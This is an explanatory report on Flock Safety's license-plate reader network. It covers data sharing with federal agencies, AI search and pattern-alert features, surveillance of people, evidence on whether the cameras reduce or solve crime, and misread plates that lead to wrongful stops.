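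Langley thinks each community should choose which laws its cameras enforce, but a town can lose that choice when it shares scans with other towns. Suppose one town forbids its officers to help ICE and a town in another state encourages it. If both have joined National Lookup, an officer in the second town can run a plate for ICE and get scans from the first, so the second town's choice also applies to the first town's cameras. Stanley made this objection to something Langley had told Vice News years earlier, that Flock gives its customers "the tools to decide".

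### Flock's testimony in West Virginia

State lawmakers have had trouble getting a consistent account of federal access from Flock. On August 9, 2026, Kevin Kane, the company's director of government affairs, answered questions from a West Virginia legislative committee for more than an hour. Coyne (2026) reports in *‘Not too reassured’* that Kane left the committee's members unimpressed. Lawmakers led by Delegate Tristan Leavitt, a Republican, then sent Flock written questions.

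McElhinny (2026), in *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again*, describes a November 9 video appearance by two other Flock officials: Dan Haley, the chief legal officer, and Matt Fanto, who directs product security and privacy. Haley conceded that several members had found some of Kane's answers unsatisfactory, but he was confident that Kane had been honest and said the tone of the lawmakers' later letters had puzzled him. When Delegate Kayla Young, a Democrat, asked how many customers Flock had in the state, Haley first said "a relatively small number", then that he didn't know, and finally that he believed it was about 10 or 11. He couldn't give even a range for the number of cameras but promised to find out.

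Haley testified that federal agencies were Flock customers and could receive a town's data through one-to-one sharing. This contradicted what Flock had told the lawmakers in August, that federal agencies couldn't access local camera data. It was consistent with Lewbel's statement in June, because many federal agencies, including the FBI, are outside the Department of Homeland Security. Langley's statement of August 2025 had already referred to "federal customers" and put Haley in charge of making sure that towns could decide whether to share with them.

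## What AI adds to the cameras

Sharing settings determine whose scans an officer can search, and Flock's software determines what the officer can find in them. The ACLU and Flock both call this software AI, a term that covers several different abilities. The most basic is reading license plates. The software can also describe a car well enough for police to find it without the plate, and search images for whatever an officer types. The most contentious ability is picking out cars or people whose movements fit a pattern, because police can start such a search before they have a suspect or even a crime to investigate.

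### Reading the plate and describing the car

The software reads a plate by scoring every possible letter and digit for each position and keeping the most likely one. A misread character can send police after the wrong driver. Looking up the resulting text needs no further AI.

Much of what Marlow fears the network could reveal about people's habits can be inferred from the time and place of each scan. An analyst could sort a month of one car's scans by weekday and hour. If the last camera the car passes each evening is also the first it passes the next morning, its owner probably lives nearby. A cluster of scans elsewhere on weekday mornings suggests a workplace, and one at 8 p.m. every Tuesday suggests a regular appointment. A spreadsheet is enough for this, and Langley did something similar with his first camera. The guess is weaker where cameras are far apart or several people share a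 car. AI matters here mainly because it made the records cheap to collect.

The vehicle fingerprint comes from a classifier, a program trained on labeled pictures to label new images of cars. Users can later search for a gray Nissan by filtering those labels. Flock also makes such profiles of buses, trucks and bicycles, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*.

A description narrows a search more when the vehicle is unusual. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes a hypothetical search for a pickup with scratches on its left side and a dirt bike in the bed. That might match one truck in a county, while "white Toyota Camry" would match many cars.

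A more ambitious computer vision technique, called vehicle re-identification, tries to recognize the same car at different cameras. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for photographs of the same car and different lists for photographs of different cars, so the software can look for the closest match. A car can look different when the angle or light changes, and two new cars of the same model and color can look identical, so dents and stickers provide much of the useful information. Time and place also help, because a car can't pass two cameras 30 miles apart within five minutes.

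A town may be able to do this kind of analysis with cameras it already has. De Dora and Villegas Bravo write that customers can add footage from other companies' cameras and run Flock's vehicle fingerprinting on it.

### Searching with a typed description

Labels cover only features that an engineer thought to include. In February 2025 Flock announced FreeForm, which lets users search with ordinary phrases. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) gave the example "white F-150 with a ladder in the back" and presented the tool as an enhancement of the vehicle fingerprint.

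Software of this kind usually relies on a model trained on millions of captioned pictures. The model turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a photograph of a truck carrying a ladder gets numbers close to those for the phrase "truck carrying a ladder." A search returns the pictures closest by this measure to what the officer typed. Nobody has to set up a category for ladders beforehand, so an officer can run a new kind of search on last week's images. But the closest picture may still be a poor match, particularly if the right car never passed a camera.

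FreeForm can save police a lot of time. On Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, an operator with the police in Elk Grove, California, describes sometimes looking through 6,000 results for one car, and says FreeForm can bring up three instead. The operator doesn't say how often those three include the right car.

FreeForm can now also search for people. Flock Safety suggests typing "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a search. The company says results for people come from video feeds, while results for vehicles come from both video and plate readers. Officers can also search cameras that other organizations share with them.

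Officers can also leave a search running. Wired reporters reconstructed part of the interface from code that Flock sends to officers' browsers, and found a feature that TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes as an "AI-powered watch list". An officer marks part of a city, and the software monitors the video cameras there until someone fits a description, such as "person wearing scrubs". Near a hospital, that search would repeatedly flag nurses. The interface displays a warning that AI can make mistakes. It also lets officers rate the results, and the software uses those ratings to refine them.

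### Alerts about cars that nobody reported

Along with FreeForm, Flock announced three features that analyze many scans together, on sale from March 2025 as part of a package called Enhanced LPR:

- **Plate Swap Insights** finds a plate that has appeared on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days, which may mean that someone has moved a stolen plate.
- **Multi-State Insights** alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in more than one state.
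- **Hotlist Hotspot Insights** shows where hotlist alerts are most frequent, so that a department can send patrols there.

In *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, Stanley (2025) objected that Flock's software produces suspicion, referring to its Multi-State Insights feature. Flock's description doesn't make clear who decides that a vehicle is suspect. If police must first put the car on a hotlist, the feature only tells them that a car they already want has crossed a state line. Stanley thinks the software decides. His reading has some support, since Flock urges departments in its advertising to use their scans to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states."

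Plate Swap is a clearer example, because it can flag a plate that no officer has asked about. It is also one of the easier cases to defend, because putting a stolen plate on a car is a crime, unlike driving from Georgia to Florida. But a misread plate could look like a swap, and so could two cars from different states with the same plate number. A department that keeps scans for seven days would also have only that much history to check for swaps.

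Stanley describes two related searches. Convoy Search finds vehicles that often appear together, presumably by counting how often two plates pass the same camera within a short time. That could expose a car scouting the road for a drug shipment, but a couple who drive to work in separate cars would also match. The other finds vehicles seen at several places, which is useful after a string of burglaries.

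Stanley complains that outsiders know nothing about the algorithms' logic, training data or error rates. He worries that a model trained on past crimes would treat people from poor neighborhoods as suspicious. That would be a serious flaw in a trained model, but a fixed rule can find a swapped plate or a convoy without training. Bias could still enter through where the cameras are placed. Hotspot Insights is vulnerable to this because a neighborhood without cameras produces no alerts, however many stolen cars drive through it.

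### Nova and the breached data

Flock Nova, a platform that Flock was giving to selected police departments in early 2025, connects scans, which contain no names, with records that do. Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025) lists a department's case files, 911 dispatch logs and jail records as sources, along with public records and information from the open internet. It compares Nova to an experienced assistant who knows where every file is. When an officer asks a question, Nova queries the separate databases, which reduces the need to copy them into one place. It also keeps a permanent record of what the officer did.

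In May 2025, 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* reported on leaked company material in which staff questioned the ethics of using hacked data in Nova. The sources under discussion included a 2021 breach of the parking app ParkMobile, according to 404 Media's *Flock Decides Not to Use Hacked Data in People Search Tool*. Flock told employees on May 30 that Nova would not include hacked data.

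In a public statement that day, Flock accused the reporting of relying on "rumors, early product discussions" and private internal conversations. But it also confirmed that some of Nova's first users were already working with breached data and that the company had considered using such data before deciding against it. The leak therefore accurately showed that Flock was considering the data, although the company hadn't yet decided whether to use it.

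Critics doubt that the matter ended there. Van Pelt's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Said It Does Not Use Dark Web* cites another writer's code analysis, which found that Nova's interface can fetch and display a source called "Dark Data", with fields for Social Security and credit card numbers. This shows that someone built the interface to handle such data, but not that Flock supplies any. The code could be left over from the abandoned plan, or it could serve departments that bring their own breached data. Flock's promise doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it covers only data that Flock itself supplies.

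### The assistant first called Nightshift

Nova also provided the data for Flock's most ambitious AI product, Nightshift, an assistant that answers typed requests much as ChatGPT does. Langley demonstrated it at a police chiefs' conference in Denver in October 2025. *Up close*, an article by Perry that Flock sponsored, reports Langley's example of a series of armored truck robberies. In under a minute, Nightshift could search every camera in a city for cars tailing the trucks, check the owners for earlier arrests and notify someone. Langley said that this work takes crime analysts days.

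Wired reported on the assistant in August 2026, after Flock had renamed it OS Investigate. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron reconstructed it from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The files contained prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. They are good evidence of how Flock meant officers to use the tool, but they can't show how accurate it is or which requests the servers refuse.

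The files held 69 ready-made prompts, which officers can edit before sending, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. Some automate routine work, such as finding the vehicles seen near a known plate. But 19 of the prompts Wired examined concern patterns, and 14 need only a place, a time period and a behavior, with no plate, name or physical description. One prompt looks for possible witnesses among the vehicles most often seen in a neighborhood over 14 days, twice as long as Flock's recommended retention period.

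Another prompt requests a list of everyone arrested more than twice in two years, a map of their homes and a "workup" on three of them. The tool can link names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a license plate. It requests a reason, but apparently accepts one of any length.

Flock did not dispute these features. Its spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, told Wired that OS Investigate was separate from the license plate product and still in development with a small group of police partners, and that its capabilities might change before a wider release. He is right that a prompt in a test version may never reach most officers. That the tool is a separate product is less reassuring, because it searches scans from the same plate readers.

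Flock also says that investigators would use information their agencies can already access. That may be true of each database, but time and cost used to limit how many people police could look into. If a task that took an analyst days now takes a minute, police can look into far more people on much weaker grounds.

Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports that Noel Pichardo, a former police officer who reviewed the software for Wired, said it "sounds completely insane". A serving officer felt "slightly uncomfortable" about the witness search but thought police should use every tool available. Buchodi, the pseudonymous security researcher who worked on the reconstruction, said the tool could flag many innocent activities and still be quite useful. Marlow was concerned about the wording, arguing that asking the software to find criminal patterns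 gets a different answer from asking whether there are any.

### From three shops to a list of cars

One of the prompts flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. A scan shows only that a car passed the camera, so the software has to count passing a shop as visiting it. Suppose a town has cameras beside six shops, and 40,000 private vehicles drive through it in three days. If each car has a one-in-eight chance of passing any given shop, and those chances are independent, the search will flag about 2.9 percent of the cars, or almost 1,200, for passing at least three shops.

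Perhaps two of them belong to shoplifters. The rest belong to people such as a parent buying school clothes, a commuter who drives past three shopping centers, and a courier delivering meals in her own car. Gizmodo notes that the real tool filters out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and business-owned vans, but the courier would stay on the list. The list would probably be longer in practice, because a driver who passes one shop often passes its neighbors too.

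The officer might then ask which of the owners have been arrested before. If one in ten has, about 120 cars remain. Their owners now look more suspicious, although the officer has learned only that they were arrested before. If the shoplifters have never been arrested, the search drops them from the list.

A search that starts with crimes works far better. Suppose thieves struck three of the shops at known times, and 80 cars passed each shop within half an hour of the theft. A car picked at random from the 40,000 has a 1-in-500 chance of being among the 80 at one shop, and a 1-in-125-million chance of being among them at all three, so chance alone would almost never produce a match. The courier might still appear, because her work takes her past the same shops, but police would have a handful of cars to check instead of 1,200.

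Both searches use the same cameras and software, so requiring officers to begin with reported crimes would spare most innocent drivers while keeping much of the tool's value. Flock plans to require case codes for searches by the end of 2026, but The Next Web points out that the company designed its new safeguards for searches that a person starts, not for automatically generated leads.

Langley's main safeguard is that a person can retrace every step the assistant takes. "In court, you can't say, 'The AI said he's a suspect,'" he told the conference. Retracing the steps would catch a software error, but it wouldn't help the parent or the commuter, because in their case the software did what the officer asked.

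### Whether Flock's cameras follow people

Flock has said for years that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". That claim is much easier to defend for its plate readers than for its full range of products. KWQC's *Flock says its cameras don't track people. Its training videos say otherwise* (2026) found company training videos in which police use the system to track suspects "from location to location to location."

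Police use Flock's FreeForm feature to search for people. In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported at least hundreds of these searches, with descriptions such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard". Some covered many hundreds of cameras at once. They are far less common than plate searches, but they show that departments around the country use the feature.

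Some of the searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their politics. According to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, Flock denies that anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality. Wired found that the software blocks some such terms. The logged searches may be older than the block, or officers may have used words it doesn't catch. A log entry also doesn't prove that the search returned anything. A word filter can't fully prevent such searches, because an officer can describe a headscarf or a campaign hat instead.

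Other searches concern behavior that may be legal. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports that police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. The article gives 1,200 as both the number of logs and the number of cameras, so the figure doesn't reliably show how often this happened. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes Flock training on how to police events. In one example, the trainer demonstrated FreeForm alerts, and officers preparing for an illegal street-racing show would look for mismatched wheels and car club stickers, though a club sticker can indicate who a driver's friends are without being evidence of a crime.

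FreeForm doesn't use facial recognition. It relies on clothing, visible objects and associated vehicles, and "is not designed to identify a specific person", according to Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security*. Its results can still help police identify someone. If a video camera shows a person getting into a car, police can get the plate number from a plate reader and the registered owner's name from state records. De Dora and Villegas Bravo add that officers can download footage and run it through a separate facial recognition system.

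Flock's Condor video cameras, which officers can set to zoom in on people automatically, are the clearest example. In late 2025, 404 Media's reporters watched footage from several that Flock had accidentally left open to the internet. Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* quotes their account of one that zoomed in on a man rollerblading along a path in Brookhaven, Georgia, and tracked him. Flock Safety's *Video Cameras* advertises alerts that tell customers when a person appears. Such a camera can protect an empty construction site at night, but in a park it follows people who have every right to be there.

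It is less clear whether plate readers record video. Langley denies it, but Stanley reported in 2025 that Flock had announced live feeds and 15-second clips from its plate readers, and 404 Media found that salespeople had pitched the upgrade to cities. Langley himself told *Forbes* that police could "open up the five nearest cameras in real time". Either Langley understated what the cameras can do or the company quietly withdrew the feature. Towns have reason to ask which, because FreeForm can search for people wherever it has a video feed.

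Drones weaken another of Flock's assurances. The company argues that a scan can't show where a car went between two cameras, but its Alpha drone can. An alert from a Flock camera can launch the drone automatically, and the drone then follows the vehicle from above and streams live video to officers. According to Langley, its zoom lens can read a plate from 2,000 feet away, and it can stay at a scene for 20 to 30 minutes. This is tracking in the ordinary sense of the word, though it may be a safer way to follow a stolen car than a high-speed chase.

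### What is on sale, in trial and withdrawn

Flock has announced more than it has delivered, and both its critics and its salespeople sometimes describe a planned feature as if every town had it. The table gives each product's status as of early December 2026, or its last known status if Flock has announced nothing newer.

| Product or feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Plate reading and vehicle fingerprint | In use |
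| FreeForm | In use for vehicles, and for people where there is video |
| Plate Swap, Multi-State and Hotspot Insights | On sale since March 2025 |
| Nova | With selected departments in 2025 |
| OS Investigate, formerly Nightshift | In trial in August 2026 |
| Steerable video cameras | On sale |
| Video from plate readers | Announced in 2025; Langley denied it in 2026 |
| Drones | On sale |
| Gunshot detection | On sale |
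| "Human distress" detection | Announced in October 2025, abandoned in July 2026 |
| Breached data in Nova | Considered, then ruled out in May 2025 |
| Video sharing with Ring | Announced in October 2025, canceled in February 2026 |

Flock's gunshot detectors record short clips of sound and use AI to recognize gunfire. Flock announced that the detectors would also listen for "human distress", and its advertising showed police receiving an alert about screaming. EFF objected to microphones that listen for human voices on public streets, and Flock dropped the idea after a public backlash. Distress alerts might also have been unreliable. In San Jose, the gunshot alerts were right only about half the time in early 2023, though accuracy rose to 81 percent that July after Flock recalibrated the sensors. Screams would probably have been harder to judge than gunfire, since children scream when they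 play.

The Ring plan would have let owners of Amazon's doorbell cameras share video with police through Flock. A Super Bowl advertisement showed Ring's AI searching a neighborhood's cameras for a lost dog, which made many viewers think about what else the AI could find. The two companies canceled the plan afterward.

Flock is putting more effort into drones. In August Langley called them the company's fastest-growing business, and when Flock cut its staff in December, its statement *An Important Update on Our Team* listed drones first among the products it would now focus on.

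## How much crime the cameras help solve

Langley's figure of more than a million solved crimes a year appears to come from a survey of Flock's own customers. Nearly 700 police agencies in 43 states answered it, according to Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). Some agencies had counted the cases in which Flock helped, and the others gave a rough percentage. Flock weighted 307 of these percentages by each agency's crime figures and concluded that its products had helped with about 20 percent of the cases its customers solved in 2025.

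The million includes much more than those solved cases. Flock added investigations in which its system only supplied a lead, help that customers gave to neighboring departments, drone flights and missing people. It describes the total as investigations and incidents that its technology "supported", and calls its figures "directional estimates". Langley's phrase "crimes solved" goes far beyond what the survey showed.

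Flock estimates that its customers handle a little over 40 percent of the country's crime. If Flock helped with 20 percent of the cases those customers solved, it helped with about 8 percent of all solved cases. The FBI collected reports of about 14 million offenses for 2024, and Flock says that most reported crimes go unsolved. Even if police had solved half of the 14 million, Flock would have helped with fewer than 600,000 cases.

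Langley also wrote that Flock had "detected" over 20,000 stolen cars and over 1,000 missing people in July 2026. A detection presumably means that a camera read a plate on a hotlist, which Flock can count without asking the police. Thieves stole about 650,000 vehicles in the United States in 2025, or 54,000 a month, so 20,000 would equal more than a third of a month's thefts if each detection was a different car. But an officer still has to be free to go after the car. According to Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026), police in Oakland, California, received so many of these alerts that they turned them off.

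The number of missing people roughly agrees with Flock's estimate from the survey that it helps find about 10,000 a year, with a plausible range of 8,000 to 19,600. Flock has no comparison for either figure. Many missing people come home on their own, so neither figure shows how many were found sooner, or in time, because of the cameras.

### The claim about a tenth of reported crime

In February 2024, Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* claimed that the company's technology was used to solve a tenth of reported U.S. crime, or 700,000 crimes a year. According to IPVM, a surveillance research firm, two Flock employees wrote the study behind the claim after consulting two academics. They surveyed customers in the spring of 2023 and kept the 123 agencies whose answers were detailed enough to analyze, according to Flock Safety. They then applied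 the results to all of Flock's customers. That step is risky because an agency that has kept careful records of Flock's successes may well have had more of them than an agency that hasn't.

One of the two academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, soon distanced himself from the study. "I personally would have done things much differently," he said in 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. He had changed the direction of his research on Flock because police records were "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistics. Other criminologists told *Forbes* and 404 Media that the study didn't meet academic standards, and some thought it was just marketing.

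According to Security Informed, Flock also reported that an agency with 20 more Flock customers within 50 kilometers had a 1 percent higher clearance rate (the share of crimes that police solve). The company presented this as a benefit of sharing, but agencies surrounded by other customers are mostly in metropolitan areas and may differ from remote ones in budget, staffing and the crimes they handle.

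The 2025 survey gives another reason to doubt the older claim. If Flock helps with about 8 percent of solved cases, and police solve fewer than half of reported crimes, it helps solve less than 4 percent of reported crimes. The comparison is rough because the two surveys counted offenses differently. But Flock had many more cameras in 2025 than in 2023, so the share should have gone up.

Flock's claims about individual towns are also doubtful. The company credited its cameras with an 80 percent drop in residential burglaries in San Marino, California, between early 2020 and the same period in 2021. Cyrus Farivar checked the claim for *Forbes* in 2024 and found that burglaries had risen slightly, while serious crime had hardly changed. He also questioned Flock's claims about Fort Worth, Dayton and Lexington. Flock spokesperson Josh Thomas replied that the case studies were meant to show how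 different communities use the technology to clear more cases. Even an accurate figure from San Marino would have been weak evidence, because the small suburb has few burglaries in any season and the pandemic was keeping people at home in early 2021, which deters burglars.

### Why a camera's help is hard to count

All these surveys record whether police used Flock in a case they solved, but not whether they would have solved it anyway, which is hard for even an honest detective to know.

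Suppose a city has 1,000 car thefts a year and its police solve 100 of them. The city then installs cameras. The next year it again has 1,000 thefts, the police solve 110, and the files for 60 of the solved cases mention a camera. A survey would credit the cameras with those 60 cases, more than half of the total solved, even though the police solved only 10 more than the year before. They would probably have solved the other 50 through a witness, a fingerprint or a traffic stop. The cameras may still have saved detectives many hours on those 50 cases, which would help a short-staffed department.

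A survey can also understate how useful the cameras are, because crimes they deter leave no case file. To measure both effects, researchers have to compare places with cameras to similar places without them.

Clearance rates can mislead because they can rise even when police don't solve more crimes. In South Dakota, the rate for stolen vehicles went from 12 percent in 2024 to 16 percent in 2025, according to KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*. Police made almost the same number of arrests in both years, but the rate rose because thefts fell by 27 percent.

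### Trials of readers on patrol cars

The strongest research designs assign license plate readers at random, so only chance determines which places get them. Researchers have done this only with readers mounted on police cars, a different product from Flock's.

In 2011 Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University published a trial from two neighboring jurisdictions in northern Virginia. Officers took license plate readers to randomly chosen hot spots for auto theft, and the researchers found no detectable effect on theft. The readers produced only ten matches for stolen cars or plates, so they had few chances to affect it. *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) describes a trial in Mesa, where a special squad worked routes that car thieves often used. The squad used readers on some routes, chosen at random, and checked plates by hand on others. The readers led to more recovered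 cars and arrests, but thefts did not fall.

A later test covered 785 patrols at 33 hot spots in a large suburban jurisdiction over four and a half months. Officers stayed 15 to 30 minutes, some with a license plate reader and some without. The patrols with readers deterred no more crime than the others. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* concludes that little evidence supports using readers on general patrol to prevent crime.

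These results weaken the case that plate readers deter thieves, but they can't be applied directly to Flock. A patrol car covers a road for half an hour, while a pole-mounted camera records traffic all day and leaves detectives a record to search later.

### Studies of fixed cameras

In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) studied a populous city that had installed nearly 100 fixed readers. Police there solved more auto thefts and robberies afterward, particularly where the readers were concentrated. The improvement was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other influences, so chance could explain it. In *LPR Deployment in the Field*, their research center, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, still reports "tentative evidence" of modest gains in solving these two crimes.

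Atlantic City, New Jersey, was a promising place to test license plate readers because it is on an island. Its police put readers from a company other than Flock on every road in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) compared crime trends before and after the police installed them. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell, but violent crime as a whole did not.

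The study had no comparison city, so something else may have caused the drop, as Shjarback acknowledged in City Journal. He also reported that malfunctions limited the cameras to 61 percent of the hours they should have covered, and that police documented only 72 vehicle stops after alerts in two years. That is fewer than one a week, too few for many thieves to notice. If the cameras did reduce car theft there, it was probably because detectives used stored scans or because thieves overestimated the cameras. Shjarback says the scans helped detectives identify cars that had dropped off or picked up a shooter.

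*Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2025) concludes from results like these that the effect of plate readers depends heavily on how a department uses them. A town whose officers are too busy to respond to alerts shouldn't expect the same results as one with a dedicated auto theft squad.

### The 2026 study of Flock's customers

The best evidence on Flock itself is a working paper released in 2026 by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers. Flock did not pay for the paper but supplied the dates its cameras went live, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The paper covers 216 agencies that installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023, and 3,108 that did not. Mourtgos and Adams measured how car theft changed in the year after each agency's cameras went live, then subtracted the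 change in agencies of similar size that had no cameras yet. This removes national trends, such as the surge in car theft after 2019.

The study found that car theft fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison agencies, and that the share of thefts leading to an arrest rose by 15.9 percent. Police nationally made an arrest in 8.2 percent of car thefts in 2023, so a 15.9 percent increase would bring that rate to 9.5 percent, or only 13 more arrests for every 1,000 stolen cars.

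The method works only if the agencies with and without cameras would have had the same trends without them. In *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (2026), Matthew West, a researcher at the Institute for Justice, argues that they were already diverging. He points out that thefts in the agencies that bought Flock were falling faster than elsewhere for four months before the cameras went live, and that arrests were rising for three. His employer is suing two cities over plate readers and has an interest in the answer, but he took these numbers from the tables of the paper he is criticizing.

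Mourtgos and Adams suggest that the early changes may have appeared because some agencies had pilot cameras or recorded the wrong start date, in which case the cameras' effect is real but began before the recorded date. They also concede that a department may have bought the cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, which could have reduced thefts by itself. Their data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Departments also tend to buy cameras when thefts are unusually high, and unusually high numbers often fall without any intervention.

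The 11 percent figure also depends on giving more weight to agencies with more car theft. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) reports from West's analysis that the change is not statistically significant when agencies are weighted equally or by population. Flock presents this as good news, because the cameras "appear to help most where the problem is worst". That may be true, but the places with the most car theft were also the most likely to have launched a wider campaign against it, and the most likely to see a temporary spike pass. West adds that the pandemic and a social media craze for stealing Kias and Hyundais hit different cities at different times.

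West puts more trust in the paper's finding that the ratio of car thefts to other property crimes fell by 5.2 percent, because the two groups of agencies had similar trends in that ratio beforehand. If car theft fell by 11 percent and the ratio by only about 5, other property crime must have fallen by about 6 percent in the same places, assuming both results weight the agencies alike. Plate readers could have caused that wider fall by deterring some burglars and shoplifters who drive, but it could just as easily have come from more policing, so 5 percent is a safer estimate of the cameras' effect on car theft than 11.

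In Flock's survey, 42 percent of 330 agencies said that Flock had been involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Mourtgos and Adams's paper found no detectable improvement in the return of stolen vehicles overall, but the typical car that police recovered came back about six hours sooner. Both results make sense if most of the cars that Flock spots would have turned up anyway. Mourtgos and Adams write in City Journal that most recovered vehicles are found by their owners or turn up abandoned or crashed.

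None of this research tests whether the cameras help solve murders and kidnappings, the cases Flock's defenders mention most often. These crimes are too rare in most towns for a camera's effect to show up in the statistics, though one solved murder can matter more to a town than a hundred recovered cars. The Brown University investigation is good evidence that stored scans can be decisive in a particular case, but one investigation can't show how often that will happen.

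### What it means that under 1 percent of scans relate to crime

Critics often point out that far fewer than 1 percent of scans have any known connection to a crime. California's state auditor found in 2020 that 99.9 percent of the 320 million images the Los Angeles police had stored showed vehicles that weren't on a hotlist when photographed. Flock reports that it records 20 billion scans a month and detected 20,000 stolen cars in July, or one for every million scans.

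This confirms the factual part of the ACLU's complaint, that the vast majority of people the system records are not suspected of anything. But the percentage is a poor measure of whether the cameras help solve crimes. It depends mostly on traffic, so moving a camera from a quiet street to a highway would lower it even if the police solved as many cases. It also leaves out scans that become useful later, such as the scans of the Brown gunman's car before the shooting. At Flock's national average, the 70 cameras in that case would have made about 11.5 million scans in 30 days, of which 14 showed his car.

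Nobody could have picked out those 14 scans beforehand, which is the argument for keeping every scan for a while. The evidence on how long to keep them is weaker than it looks, because Langley's statistic that over 90 percent of searches happen within a week covers only searches without a full plate number. A detective who reopens an old case often has the full plate number, and Langley gave no figure for searches with one.

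### A study that would settle the matter

West thinks it is unrealistic to use a lottery to decide which police departments get cameras. A lottery that only decides who gets them first would be easier to accept. If 200 departments had signed contracts and Flock could install 100 systems this year, the first 100 could be drawn at random, and the rest would serve as the comparison group until their own cameras arrived. Researchers would compare thefts, arrests and convictions in the two groups, and check whether crime had simply moved to the next town.

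The trial would need about 7,500 car thefts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the arrest rate from 8.2 to 9.5 percent. Thefts within one city tend to resemble one another, so in practice the trial would need more, and few cities could run it alone.

A second trial could test the value of stored scans separately from that of alerts, since Flock and supporters of stricter rules disagree over the stored scans. Every department would keep its alerts, but in randomly chosen burglary and car theft cases, detectives could search only the last 48 hours of scans. The limit would not apply to murders or missing people. If police solved as large a share of the restricted cases as of other burglaries and car thefts, a short retention period would do little harm to ordinary investigations.

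Even when cameras aren't assigned by lottery, researchers can improve on before-and-after claims. *Sensor to Responder* (2025) proposes comparing departments that adopt Flock at different times, as Mourtgos and Adams did, and using synthetic controls. A synthetic control combines data from other cities, weighted to closely match the studied city's past crime, to estimate what would have happened there without cameras.

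The City of San Francisco credited its first 100 Flock cameras, of a planned 400, with helping to sustain a 33 percent drop in property crime. But car break-ins had begun to fall sharply in September 2023, when the mayor, police chief and district attorney launched an operation against organized theft crews, according to *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), from the local advocacy group GrowSF. That decline began before the cameras were installed, so they can't have started it, though they may have helped to keep crime down.

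### What happened where the cameras went off

Both sides already cite cities that have stopped using Flock as evidence of how the cameras affect crime. Denver's more than 100 Flock cameras went off when the city's contract expired at the end of March 2026. Car thefts then declined, but they were also down by 39 percent across Colorado, and *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026) quotes an explanation that there was "not a single reason". In Richmond, California, car thefts rose by 33 percent after the city switched its cameras off, according to Garry's List, a site that campaigns for the cameras.

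Neither city provides strong evidence of how much the cameras help. Denver's decline might have been larger with cameras, and thefts in a city of Richmond's size can vary widely from one period to the next. Cars stolen in either city could still pass cameras in neighboring towns. Denver also switched to Axon's readers, so it will soon be a test of changing vendors rather than going without cameras.

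Studying many such cities together could prove much more. Over 200 communities have ended or plan to end their contracts. Where a contract simply ran out, the date was usually set a year or more in advance, so it is much less likely to depend on recent crime than a decision to buy cameras during a wave of thefts. Researchers could compare these places with towns whose contracts had longer to run, leaving out those that switched to another vendor. If Mourtgos and Adams's estimate is right, car theft should rise by roughly a tenth in the hardest-hit places within a year after the cameras are shut off.

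## Misread plates and wrongful stops

License plate readers can send police after the wrong car. Sometimes the camera misreads a character or mistakes which state issued the plate. Sometimes it reads the plate correctly, but the hotlist is wrong or out of date. Officers can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate scan. Flock's main safeguard is having an officer check the plate before acting, which works much better against some of these mistakes than others.

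### How an innocent driver sets off an alert

Cameras confuse characters that look alike, such as 0 and O or 2 and 7, especially when dirt or a plate frame covers part of them. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in Sherwood, Arkansas, where a Flock camera misread the plate on a couple's SUV. Officers held the couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back seat.

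The system also has to identify the state, because two states can issue the same plate number. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, detained a woman and four children at gunpoint after another company's reader matched their car to a stolen motorcycle with the same plate number from a different state. Langley says Flock compares both the plate and the state with the hotlist before it sends an alert, but this helps only if the camera reads the state correctly. Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* reports that a 2021 test by IPVM, a surveillance research firm, found that Flock misidentified the state on roughly one plate in ten. Flock's own figure is under 3 percent.

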